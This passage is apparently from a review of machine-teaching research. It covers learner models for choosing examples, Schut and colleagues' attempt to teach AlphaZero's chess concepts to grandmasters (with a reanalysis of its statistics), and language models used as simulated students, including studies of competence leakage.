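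To adapt a lesson to one person, a researcher has to estimate c from that person's answers, which takes a lot of data. If someone answers A on 73% of 20 trials with the item at 4, the standard error is about 10 percentage points, so any value of c from about 0.27 to 0.79 is plausible. This may be one reason researchers tend to fit these models to the average of a group.

### Learners who remember only a few examples at a time

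People probably don't consult everything they remember each time they make a decision. One theory holds that examples come to mind one by one, the most similar ones most often, until the evidence for one category is ahead by some amount γ. Averaged over many decisions, this gives almost the same formula as before:

P(A) = (similarity to A)^γ / ((similarity to A)^γ + (similarity to B)^γ)

With γ = 1, the learner answers according to the first example that comes to mind. With a very large γ, the learner consults so many examples that the more similar category nearly always wins. In the example above, someone with c = 0.1 and γ = 5 would choose A for the item at 4 with probability 0.73, as would someone with c = 0.5 and γ = 1. After a lesson with only one example of each category, these two people would have the same probability of choosing A on every test item, so no test could distinguish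 them.

Patil and colleagues used this model to find the best 20 examples for teaching people to sort lines into two categories by length. The categories overlapped, so even the best possible classifier would be wrong 21.6% of the time. They set c, γ and a third parameter, which represents irrelevant memories, by fitting the model to average results from an earlier experiment by Giguère and Love. A second version, with γ ten times higher, represented a learner with almost unlimited memory. The two versions predicted very different error rates for the same four lessons.

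| Lesson | Predicted errors, limited memory | Predicted errors, almost unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|
| Two clumps of lines far from the boundary | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Lines spread evenly outwards from the boundary | 26.1% | 21.6% |
| Random lines | 33.2% | 26.2% |
| Two clumps of lines near the boundary | 39.7% | 21.6% |

Patil and colleagues randomly assigned 600 crowd workers to the four lessons, then tested everyone on 60 lines without feedback. People did best with the far clumps and the evenly spread lines, worse with random lines, and worst with the near clumps. This matches the limited-memory version, which had surprisingly predicted that one carefully constructed lesson would be worse than a random one. Poor eyesight does not explain the result, since 97% of participants could tell which of two lines from the near clumps was longer.

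The evidence for the lesson that the model ranked first is limited in two ways. Patil and colleagues found no significant difference between the far clumps and the evenly spread lines, although the model predicted a gap of 1.6 points, which would be hard to detect. The random lesson had a second disadvantage, because some of its lines carried the less likely label for their length, while the other three lessons always gave the more likely label. The comparison between near and far clumps avoids this problem and is the best evidence for the model.

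The model was much less useful for predicting individual results. Each person in the random group saw a different set of lines, so the model could predict a separate error rate for each person. These predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with the actual error rates, and so accounted for about 7% of the variation between people.

Forgetting over days or weeks is another limit on memory, and software does fit its parameters for this to individuals. Vocabulary flashcard programs estimate how quickly the chance of recalling a word falls after each review. Zhu and colleagues describe an approach that estimates how hard each word is and how students differ, starting from what is typical of other students, so the review schedule improves as more people use it. Fitting a model to one person is easier with vocabulary than with a new concept because the same person answers hundreds of similar questions.

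### Learners who jump to a new idea after a mistake

Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, describe a learner who considers one hypothesis at a time. The learner keeps it as long as it gives the right answers. After a mistake, the learner jumps to another hypothesis at random, with a preference for those that have done better so far. The chance of landing on a hypothesis is proportional to its starting probability, multiplied by the following factor for each past example it would have got wrong:

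1 / (1 + exp(α × confidence))

An error's confidence is how sure the learner would have been of the wrong answer if they had believed the hypothesis. With α = 2, a hypothesis keeps 12% of its weight after an error with confidence 1, and 45% after an error with confidence 0.1. If α is infinite, a single error eliminates the hypothesis, as in Goldman and Kearns's theory.

Each learner in this model switches hypotheses abruptly, but Singla and colleagues prove that the share of learners holding each hypothesis follows a smooth formula. A class of such learners can therefore look, on average, much like one Bayesian learner who gradually changes their mind. The formula also lets a teacher plan a lesson for a whole group without knowing which hypothesis each person holds. Finding the shortest good lesson is NP-hard here too, so Singla and colleagues' program adds one example at a time, each time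 choosing the one with the largest predicted improvement. They prove that its lessons are not much longer than necessary.

The program also needs a list of hypotheses that people might hold. To teach the difference between butterflies and moths, Singla and colleagues first asked 60 workers to label 160 pictures and worked out the rule each seemed to be using. To teach people to recognise an endangered woodpecker, the researchers took 13 visible features, such as a red crown, and listed every rule that uses one or two of them. They then added the correct rule, which uses three, for a total of 339.

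They then taught these two tasks to 300 and 520 crowd workers respectively, and taught another 780 to recognise an invented species of insect. Everyone took a test on new pictures without feedback. On all three tasks, people taught by the program did better than people who had no lesson.

The comparison with other lessons of the same length is less clear. The program's lessons beat those designed for a learner who eliminates every wrong hypothesis, both for the woodpeckers (p = 0.002) and for the invented insects (p = 0.05). Against random examples, the p-values were 0.07 for the woodpeckers and 0.05 for the insects. These tests treat each group's average as one observation, so they use few data points despite the large number of workers.

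The lessons for the perfect learner started with the hardest pictures, close to the boundary. The program's own lessons went from easy pictures to harder ones, although nobody had programmed that order. It follows from the model, because a hypothesis loses more weight when it misclassifies an obvious case with high confidence.

Singla and colleagues set α to 2 instead of fitting it to their workers, after simulations in which any value from 1 to 5 worked about as well as the learner's true value. Allowing for some error in the learner seems to matter more than knowing exactly how much.

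### Adapting the lesson to each answer

The lessons so far were fixed in advance. In *Becoming the Expert*, Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2015) instead chose each picture after seeing the learner's answer to the last one. Their only assumption about how people learn is that a person tends to give similar pictures the same answer. After each answer, their program predicts how the person would label every remaining picture. It then shows the picture that would most reduce the predicted errors on the rest if the person labelled it correctly.

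They tested it on handwritten Chinese characters, butterflies, sea-floor animals and leaves. Participants saw three teaching pictures per category, then were tested on ten new ones per category. Each combination of task and teaching method had between 25 and 35 participants.

| How the program chose pictures | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Adapted to the person's answers | 0.73 |
| At random | 0.67 |
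| The picture that the person seemed most likely to get wrong | 0.66 |
| The same method, but assuming that every answer was correct | 0.64 |
| Only the most typical picture of each category | 0.58 |

The gain over random pictures is modest but statistically significant (p = 0.014). It depends on responding to the learner, since the same method without real answers (fourth row) did no better than random choice. People who saw only typical pictures did well during teaching, because they saw the same few repeatedly, but had the lowest test scores. Here too, scores during the lesson are a poor guide to learning.

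The adaptive program taught the leaf categories no better than random pictures did. Each category was a genus containing several species that look different, but learners tended to assume that all its leaves would look alike and to concentrate on one species. Milli and colleagues' participants made a similar mistake by assuming that each concept had one typical length.

Johns and colleagues choose only the best next picture. A program can also plan several steps ahead, for example by asking a question now so it can choose better examples later. Rafferty and colleagues (2016), in *Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, treat teaching as this kind of planning problem. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a method for choosing actions when the true state is hidden. Here the hidden state is what the learner currently knows.

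Suppose the program starts by estimating a 50% chance that a learner has found the right rule. Learners who have found it answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and the others guess and are right half the time. A correct answer raises the estimate to 64%, while a wrong one lowers it to 17%. Asking the question takes time that the program could have used for another example, but the answer helps it decide whether to move on. The program compares sequences of examples and questions and chooses the one that should lead the learner to the right rule soonest.

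Rafferty and colleagues compared teaching plans based on different learner models, in simulations and with people. In two concept-learning tasks, people learned faster with these plans than with baseline teaching. Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, later replicated part of the model.

### Choosing rocks for geology students

Classifying rocks is a harder test of these methods, since rocks differ in many ways at once and geology students have to learn to do it. In *Tests of an exemplar-memory model of classification learning* (2018), Nosofsky, Sanders and McDaniel taught beginners to sort pictures of rocks into scientific categories, then tested an exemplar model on their answers to new pictures. In *Model-guided search for optimal natural-science-category training exemplars* (2019), Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues used the model to look for the best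 rocks to teach with.

They compared four ways of choosing the teaching examples. As the model had predicted, people classified new rocks significantly better after seeing a broad range of examples from each category than after concentrating on a small set. In the experiment on lines, by contrast, two tight clumps worked well. Both results make sense for an exemplar learner, because the best lesson depends on how widely the members of a category are scattered.

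Suppose category A has some members around position 1 and others around 9, with category B in between at 5. If the learner has seen only an A at 1 and a B at 5, and c is 0.5, the model predicts a 12% chance that the learner will call a new item at 9 an A. Adding an A example at 9 raises this to 88%. In the line example, all the short lines were on one side of the boundary, so examples clustered in one place were enough.

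The model also made systematic mistakes. Nosofsky and colleagues suspect that this happened because their list of features understated how similar rocks of the same category look to people. An extended model that corrects for this fitted the results of all four conditions much better. But they made the correction after seeing those results, so the extended model still needs to be tested by predicting the outcome of a new lesson.

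### Inferring what a learner pays attention to

If a list of features doesn't match what people see, researchers can instead infer the features from people's answers. Kondapaneni, Perona and Mac Aodha tried this in *Visual Knowledge Tracing* (2022) with butterflies, scans of the retina, and invented objects called Greebles. For each task, 150 people classified 30 random pictures with feedback and then 15 without.

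Kondapaneni and colleagues use two neural networks to model learners. The first reduces each picture to 16 numbers, which stand for visual features that all learners share. The second takes one person's history of pictures and answers and estimates how much weight that person currently gives to each feature. These weights change after every picture as the person learns. The researchers train both networks on data from some people and then predict the answers of others.

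The table below gives average precision on the pictures without feedback. Average precision measures how well the predictions match people's answers, from 0 to 1.

| Method of prediction | Butterflies | Retina scans | Greebles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing each person, with the correct label of the current picture | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Tracing each person, without that label | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
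| The same fixed weights for everyone | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Exemplar model | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Prototype model, which compares items with each category's average | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Tracing gives the best predictions for butterflies and retina scans, but only when the program also receives the correct label of the picture the person is about to classify. This is a fair advantage for planning a lesson, since a teacher knows the labels, but it complicates the comparison with the exemplar and prototype models, which predict without the label. When the tracing program also has to predict without it, the exemplar model gives better predictions on two of the three tasks, and assuming that everyone uses the same weights gives better predictions on all three.

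A version of the program that ignored the pictures, and used only the categories and the person's past answers, still scored 0.74 on both butterflies and retina scans. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from knowing which categories a person finds difficult. This casts doubt on how much the program infers about what people see. Kondapaneni and colleagues did not use the program to choose lessons, so it's not yet clear whether the inferred features would help anyone learn.

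### Whether the results extend to new knowledge

The main objection to this research is that it teaches things people already know, often with very simple materials. Line length is a single number, and experts had already sorted the butterflies and rocks. Knowledge that only a machine has may depend on features that nobody has named, or on plans that unfold over many moves. A learner model that can choose good examples of long and short lines may not help teach either.

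A category known only to experts is as new to a beginner as one known only to a machine, which answers part of the objection. Singla and colleagues invented their insects so that nobody could have seen them before, and Johns and colleagues excluded people who reported even moderate familiarity with a category. But naturalists usually defined their categories by features that people can see. A machine's categories were not chosen this way, so people may find them harder to learn.

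Another reply is that the methods also work with realistic material. Johns and colleagues' program had its largest advantage on the sea-floor pictures, the messiest of the four sets. Patil and colleagues cite work by Hornsby and Love in which people became better at classifying mammograms after training on idealised examples, with fewer ambiguous cases. School subjects also provide some evidence, such as MacLellan's partly successful simulation of fraction lessons.

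Sen, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues (2020) applied the approach to a much longer lesson in *Learning to Read through Machine Teaching*. They searched for the best sequence of 10,000 words for learning to read English aloud, about as many words as a child would meet in 80 early-reader books. Their learner was a small neural network of a type psychologists have long used to study reading. The network pronounced new words significantly more accurately after the optimised sequence than after random sequences or sequences based on how common each word is. This shows that the search is practical for a lesson of realistic length, but a child, who already has a vocabulary and can get bored, may need a different sequence from the network.

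The failures in these experiments are more informative about new knowledge than the successes. Milli and colleagues' participants expected one typical length instead of two, Johns and colleagues' participants expected all the leaves of a genus to look alike, and Nosofsky and colleagues' feature list overstated the differences between similar rocks. In each case, the model was wrong about which concepts people considered or how they saw the items. Wrong assumptions about how strongly people react to an error did less harm, at least in Singla and colleagues' simulations.

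Researchers can correct such mistakes by collecting more answers from people, as Singla and colleagues did when they asked 60 workers to label butterflies and moths before designing the lesson. This is easy when anyone can label the pictures, but much harder for a chess plan that only a few grandmasters might be able to follow.

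## The AlphaZero study: a network as student, then four grandmasters

Because human answers were scarce, Schut and colleagues used a neural network as a stand-in student and trained it on example positions for each idea they had found in AlphaZero. They kept the ideas that the network learned, then tried to teach some of them to four chess grandmasters. The study, first released in 2023 and published in 2025, is probably still the most direct attempt to find knowledge unique to a machine, estimate how teachable it is and then teach it to experts.

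### Human ideas in AlphaZero's network

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes in a chess position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search procedure uses the network to look ahead along many lines of play before the program moves. Each layer of the network turns the position into a long list of numbers, called activations. These numbers contain what the network has computed about the position, but they aren't labeled.

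In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched the network's activations for ideas that chess players already use. They used a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For an idea such as king safety, they fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions and tested the formula on 30,000 others. The formula is too simple to calculate king safety from the board, so if it can estimate king safety accurately from the activations, the network has probably already done most of the calculation.

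AlphaZero learned many human chess ideas, although it was trained without human games. Most of them could be read from its network after about 32,000 training steps. Piece value came first, and mobility and king safety came later. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the co-authors, saw much the same order in games between early versions of the program.

A probe can only find an idea that somebody has already defined. The probes mostly stopped improving about halfway through the network, and most of the patterns that an automatic method picked out in later layers remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues ended by asking whether people could go beyond finding human knowledge in the network and learn something new from it. Five of them worked on the later study.

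Schut and colleagues first checked whether there was anything new to find. They passed 17,184 positions through the network and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. In layer 19, positions from AlphaZero's games covered 8,269 directions and positions from grandmasters' games covered 7,857, a difference of 5%. In the layer that produces the move probabilities, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The raw boards showed no such difference, so greater variety in AlphaZero's positions does not seem to explain it. A direction is only a rough proxy for an idea, but the researchers used the result to choose which two layers to search.

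### From a line of play to a vector

The researchers started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo rating scale, which means it would score about 61% against the other. Any difference between them was therefore something AlphaZero had learned late in training.

From each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several rejected ones. Schut and colleagues assume that some idea explains the preference. The preferred line might make White's pieces more active, for example. To find the idea, they look for a vector v, a list with one weight for each activation, that gives the preferred line a higher score than the rejected line at every step:

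minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … , subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. Keeping the total of the weights small pushes most of them to zero, so the vector is sparse and the dot product depends on only a few activations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a layer had just three activations.

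| Position | First | Second | Third | Score with v = (0, 0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred line, step 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Rejected line, step 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Preferred line, step 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Rejected line, step 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |

The first activation is higher in the preferred line at step 1 but lower at step 2, and the second does the opposite. Only the third is higher both times, so it gets all the weight. (The example requires a gap of at least 1 between the scores, because a vector of zeros would otherwise satisfy every condition.)

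The real calculation compares the preferred line with several rejected lines that branch off at different moves. It leaves out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rates about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary. If a plan aims to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the calculation reverses the inequality.

Layer 19 has 16,384 activations, and one position supplies far fewer conditions. Many vectors could therefore fit, and the method will usually return one even if the line contains no general idea. Schut and colleagues expected this, and some or many of their vectors stood for ideas people already had or applied to only a single position.

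To see whether a vector applied more widely, the researchers ran AlphaZero's search on other positions. They kept a position as an example of the concept if, at every step, the preferred line scored higher on the same vector than a rejected one. Each example became a chess puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

### The network as student

A useful student for this test has to play chess reasonably well without yet knowing the concept. Schut and colleagues chose students from AlphaZero's checkpoints, which are copies saved throughout its training. For each concept, they took the latest checkpoint whose first-choice move matched the final version's on fewer than 20% of the concept's positions.

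The researchers randomly divided the positions into a training set and a test set. They adjusted the student on the training set to bring its move probabilities closer to those of the final AlphaZero. They then counted how often the student and the final AlphaZero chose the same move on the test set, which the student had not seen.

Almost any lesson from a much stronger player might help, so the researchers also trained a copy of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the published examples, which use a checkpoint from 16,000 training steps, students trained on positions illustrating a concept improved much more on that concept than students trained on random ones. After 50 passes through a small set of concept positions, students reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 steps of self-play.

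Students trained on a concept's positions also did better on random positions than students trained on random positions, so part of the benefit was general. The selected positions may be better training material than random ones, whatever the concept.

This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss to the 20% threshold, so a concept may have been removed because no checkpoint was weak enough on it to serve as a student, rather than because a student failed to learn it. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of AlphaZero's knowledge that nobody can learn.

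### How new the concepts were

The remaining concepts also had to be new to people. Schut and colleagues used a standard method, singular value decomposition, to extract a set of building blocks from the activations for grandmasters' games and another set from those for AlphaZero's games. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from k blocks of either kind:

novelty score = squared error with blocks from human games − squared error with blocks from AlphaZero's games

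If the human blocks leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.25, the score is 0.05. A concept passed if its score was positive for every value of k tested. This removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter, so of every 1,000 initial vectors, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

A positive score shows that a pattern fits AlphaZero's games better than grandmasters' games, but people may still know the pattern. For example, players may rarely get to use an idea they understand because their opponents avoid the positions where it works. No minimum score is required either, so a tiny difference counts if it is consistent. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is partly subjective, since almost any new plan will resemble known ones such as giving up a piece for a long-term advantage.

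### What the grandmasters did

All four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, and no two studied the same ones. In the first phase, a player tried to solve four puzzles for each concept. In the second, the player saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, the player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts, usually four for each.

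Nobody gave the players a name or description for any concept, so they had to work out which puzzles belonged together and what those puzzles had in common.

| Grandmaster | Concepts | Solved before | Solved after | Change in puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +3 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +2 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +1 |
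| All | 13 | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +11 |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Many puzzles remained unsolved even in the best results.

On one of the eight concepts, a player went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. In one of the puzzles for this concept, White wants to bring a bishop to a good central square. The grandmaster moved it there directly. AlphaZero first sends the bishop further forward, which invites Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn, and then brings it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn Black pushed was part of the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen, the most powerful piece, for a bishop and a knight. That's normally a bad trade, but here it leaves White better off. If the pawn hadn't moved, the trade would lose the game.

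In another puzzle for the same concept, White makes a quiet queen move to prepare a pawn sacrifice right in front of its own king. Players usually avoid opening lines towards their own king, but here doing so gives White more space and an advantage. The grandmaster called the queen move "useful" but found the pawn advance "not natural". Schut and colleagues say the puzzles for this concept all involve using the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces, often before an unusual sacrifice. They admit that this description may miss part of the concept.

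Another concept involves moving pieces from one side of the board to the other. In one position, White's queen and rooks are already aimed at Black's exposed king. AlphaZero pulls the queen back and regroups on the far side of the board, although most players would continue the attack. The plan is slow and gives Black time to react, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

The article gives no before-and-after score for this second concept and does not identify the five on which players failed to improve. Schut and colleagues did not release the players' individual answers for privacy reasons, so nobody else can check whether the failures had something in common, such as longer plans or a greater conflict with what players normally do.

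### How certain the gain is

Eleven extra puzzles over 13 concepts is an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero, but a standard error that small is inconsistent with their own counts.

The two concepts that got worse lost at least one puzzle each, so the eight that improved must have gained at least 13 between them to give a total of 11. The results vary least if five of the eight gained two puzzles and three gained one. In that case:

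- sum of squared changes = 5 × 2² + 3 × 1² + 2 × 1² = 25
- sum of squared differences from the mean = 25 − 11²/13 = 15.7
- standard deviation = √(15.7/12) = 1.14
- standard error = 1.14/√13 = 0.32

The true standard error is therefore at least 0.32. If it is 0.32, the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.15 to 1.54 puzzles per concept, and the p-value is about 0.02. The published totals are also consistent with a less even pattern, in which one concept gained four puzzles, another three, and six one each. The standard error would then be 0.39, and the interval would just include zero.

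Counting rises and falls gives weaker evidence. If both were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11% of the time.

The 13 results also come from only four people. If we take each player's percentage gain as one observation, the average is about 23 points. The article gives the fourth player's final score as 7 of 15 but the improvement as 6%, which fits 7 of 16. The average gain is just significant at the 5% level if that test had 15 puzzles, but just misses if it had 16.

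The grandmasters probably got better at finding AlphaZero's moves, since all four improved and the average gain was fairly large. But the result is borderline, and Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept that needs a larger follow-up.

### Other explanations for the gain

Unlike the network students, the grandmasters had no comparison group, so their gain does not measure teachability. Using different puzzles before and after is less of a problem, because Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two phases at random. This makes the scores noisier but does not favour the second test.

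Priming is a more serious possibility. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a player may start looking for quiet, strange moves in every puzzle, and so score higher without having learned any particular concept. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level always look for non-obvious ideas. That may be true, but by the third phase the players knew more about the kind of test they were taking. The network students' improvement on random positions is another reason to suspect that some of the grandmasters' gain was general.

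The marking adds another difficulty, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared its replies in a well-known opening where many players consider two moves equally good. Two of the networks gave one move a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%. A grandmaster's answer could therefore be marked correct against one version of AlphaZero and wrong against another.

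This probably affects the puzzles less than openings. The probabilities came from the network without any search, and Schut and colleagues had left out pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally. Still, a third move could be nearly as good as the solution. An independent engine could measure how much each of the grandmasters' answers weakened their position, which would separate real mistakes from reasonable alternatives.

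A better experiment would train some players on puzzles for the tested concepts and others on equally surprising AlphaZero puzzles for different concepts. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) uses a related design for two elementary tactics, the fork (attacking two pieces at once) and the pin (trapping a piece in front of a more valuable one). Everyone gets the same puzzles in the same order, with the best moves recommended. One group gets useful explanations, one gets placebo explanations, and one gets none.

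Such an experiment on AlphaZero's concepts would need far more than 13 lessons. If results vary as little as the counts allow, and the comparison group gains nothing, each group would need about 29 concept lessons for an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.85. That's roughly ten players per group at three concepts each. If the comparison group achieved half the gain, each group would need about four times as many lessons. There are too few world champions for this, but there might be enough strong grandmasters. Another team could run the experiment without access to AlphaZero's proprietary code, because Schut and colleagues have published all the puzzles.

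### Later work on the method

Nobody seems to have repeated the test with grandmasters. Later studies have mostly worked on finding concepts rather than teaching them.

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) applied the comparison of good and bad lines to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Poupart trained a second network to break the activations into many features, rather than fitting one vector per position, and encouraged some features to respond to only one of the two lines. A few hand-picked features seemed to involve rook threats or protecting pieces. Together, the features were poor at telling good lines from bad ones. When a simple classifier used them to label a line as good, it was right 58% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Poupart did not try to teach the features to anyone.

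*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) presents a method for finding ideas that people can read. A language model proposes short programs that return true or false for a position, such as "the player to move is ahead in material". The method keeps the programs that return true more often in winning positions than in losing ones. To explain a move, it picks the programs that best separate the positions after that move from the positions after a weaker one.

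Press and Golubev's test includes near misses, which are positions reached by starting along the same good line and then making an error that loses the advantage. One explanation, "Black has a pawn on d6", separated the original good positions from the bad ones, but it was also true of a near miss, so it could not be the reason for the advantage. An explanation's score is the lowest of its accuracies on good positions, bad positions and near misses. When Press and Golubev asked eight language models for explanations directly, the best average score was 17%. With their method, the averages ranged from 17% to 30%. The AlphaZero study tested its students on unseen positions but not on near misses, which might have exposed concepts that track something irrelevant.

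Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two approaches and preferred the new method's in 60% of 232 choices, with an interval from 49% to 71%. They judged the explanations but did not learn from them, so their preferences are weak evidence of teachability. Club players already know the most common ideas, such as being ahead in material or having two bishops. So far, most of the readable concepts have been familiar, while the concepts most likely to be new still exist only as vectors and sets of puzzles. Press and Golubev also mention a 2026 study by Cui and colleagues, which turns engine lines into written plans and tests whether people can use the plans when the opponent replies differently.

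Conversation might help to convey a concept that is hard to describe briefly. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why those moves fail. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes that a model give examples of a concept and write quizzes to find gaps in the learner's understanding. The learner would then say whether the concept is present in new positions. This would test understanding of the concept more directly than asking for the best move, which a player can find for other reasons.

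It's also unclear how far the concepts extend beyond standard chess. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that the AlphaZero study used only standard positions. It examines a different network that plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but drops towards amateur level in Chess960, where the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. If AlphaZero's concepts also depend on familiar arrangements, a player who learns them might be unable to use them in unfamiliar ones.

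### Whether a network can stand in for a grandmaster

Schut and colleagues list differences in teachability among the possible reasons for the grandmasters' uneven results, and they do not treat the network's success as a guarantee that people will learn. They also suspect that people have habits AlphaZero lacks, such as giving great weight to the value of the pieces. An expert may have to unlearn such a habit before a new plan looks worth considering.

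The network students differ from grandmasters in several other ways. They have the same design as their teacher, they go through the examples dozens of times, and they see the probability the teacher gives to every move. The checkpoint in the published examples may also have been a weak player. In the training run that Kramnik examined, AlphaZero after 16,000 steps valued the pieces only crudely, and it lost all 100 games to the 32,000-step version. If the two runs are comparable, some of what the student learned may have been chess that every grandmaster already knows. A network trained to play like strong human players might be a closer match to a grandmaster.

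The filter could therefore pass a concept that only another copy of AlphaZero can learn from examples, or reject one that a grandmaster would understand after a single game. The human test can't show how often either happens, because all 13 concepts had passed the filter. Players improved on eight of them, but it is unknown how many they would have improved on had the concepts come from the 97.6% that were rejected.

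## Simulated learners built from language models and from records of human play

AlphaZero's checkpoints may have been poor substitutes for grandmasters because they were not trained on any human data. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including students' questions and mistakes, and can converse with a teacher. Some newer chess networks are trained on games between people and can predict the moves of a player of a given strength. Either kind of model could help researchers choose lessons, provided that lessons that help the model also help the people it stands in for.

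### Turning a language model into a student

The simplest method is prompting, which means describing the student in the model's instructions. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) studied three simulated children that teachers talk to for practice. One of them, Raphael, is a third-grader who subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in every column, so he thinks 325 − 74 is 351 instead of 251. His profile also lists what he knows, such as subtraction facts up to 20. If a teacher shows him the correct method, he has to follow it for the moment and go back to his own on the next problem.

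Prompting leaves the model's own knowledge in place. Fine-tuning trains the model further on records of real students, which makes it more likely to write what they wrote. Fine-tuning requires records of people learning similar material, which don't exist for machine-unique knowledge. A fine-tuned model might still learn general patterns in students' behavior, such as how often they misread a question, and reproduce them in a new subject.

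Unlearning tries to remove knowledge from the model. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) started with a small language model that answered about 85% of their multiple-choice Python questions correctly. They trained it to prefer plausible wrong answers on up to 903 questions, then tested it on 730 others about the same concepts. Accuracy fell to about 75% after the mildest training and below 50% after the strongest.

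Song and colleagues then retaught the material. They trained some copies of the model on the correct answers and others on explanations from a second language model acting as a coach. Both methods restored part of the lost accuracy, but the remaining gap was wider when they had removed more of the material. In one conversation, the model first answered that a Python command hides an error message for security reasons. After coaching, it correctly answered that the command links one error to another. The question was the same both times, so this example doesn't show that the model could apply the idea elsewhere.

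No students took part, so it's unknown whether the model relearns at roughly a student's pace or has difficulty with the same concepts. Recovering knowledge that training has suppressed may also be much easier than learning it for the first time. Song and colleagues describe the unlearned model in their abstract as more like a novice than a prompted model is, but they list the comparison with prompting as future work.

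### Competence leakage

A prompted student can easily show knowledge that the person it imitates would lack, a problem called competence leakage. Xu and colleagues looked for it in 130 conversations between teachers and the simulated children. Human annotators had marked 488 of the children's 3,339 utterances as violations of the child's profile. The study included only conversations with at least one violation, so we can't infer from these numbers how common the problem is in general.

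Knowledge that the simulated child should not have had accounted for 67% of the violations in subtraction, 55% in a fifth-grade science lesson and 37% in first-grade addition. For example, when a teacher asked how many apples would be left after taking 30 from 325, the child correctly answered 295, but Raphael's method should have produced 315. In another 8% to 12% of violations, the child showed too much insight into its own thinking, for instance by saying that its mistake was to subtract the smaller digit from the larger one each time.

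Xu and colleagues then repeated the questions that had led to leaks in the subtraction and science lessons, both with and without the preceding conversation. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, the model used for the original conversations in both lessons, violated the profile again.

| How the model received the question | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| With the earlier conversation copied into its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
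| After a replay of the earlier conversation | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| After a new conversation, with the model's own new answers | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The copied and replayed conversations probably exaggerate the effect of context, because they are ones in which this model had already failed, and some may contain earlier leaks for it to build on. The increase was smaller with a new conversation. But most of the other models showed a similar pattern, and four of the five versions tested leaked least when given the question on its own. A short quiz is therefore a poor way to check that a simulated student will stay in character through a lesson.

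More capable models generally leaked less. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce leakage, and GPT-5.5 leaked slightly more in conversation with high reasoning effort than with none.

Leakage would distort comparisons between lessons. If a simulated Raphael can already subtract, he may appear to learn subtraction equally well from a clear explanation, a confusing one or a passing hint. A researcher would then overestimate how teachable subtraction is and see no difference between good and bad teaching. The danger may be smaller with machine-unique knowledge, because a language model can't leak a chess idea it doesn't have. But the model would still have an expert's vocabulary and an excellent memory for examples, and a person might need both to follow the explanation.

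### Sounding like a student, erring like one and improving like one

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* argues that leakage is hard to avoid because a model can't "unknow" what it has learned. It asks developers to state what their simulated student knows, where its errors come from and how its knowledge changes, and it grades these statements on a five-level scale:

- E0: The developer doesn't specify what the student knows.
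- E1: The student has a fixed set of knowledge or errors.
- E2: The student's knowledge changes with its place in the curriculum.
- E3: Stable misconceptions or incomplete methods produce the student's errors.
- E4: The developer has fitted both the student's knowledge and the way it changes to records of human learners.

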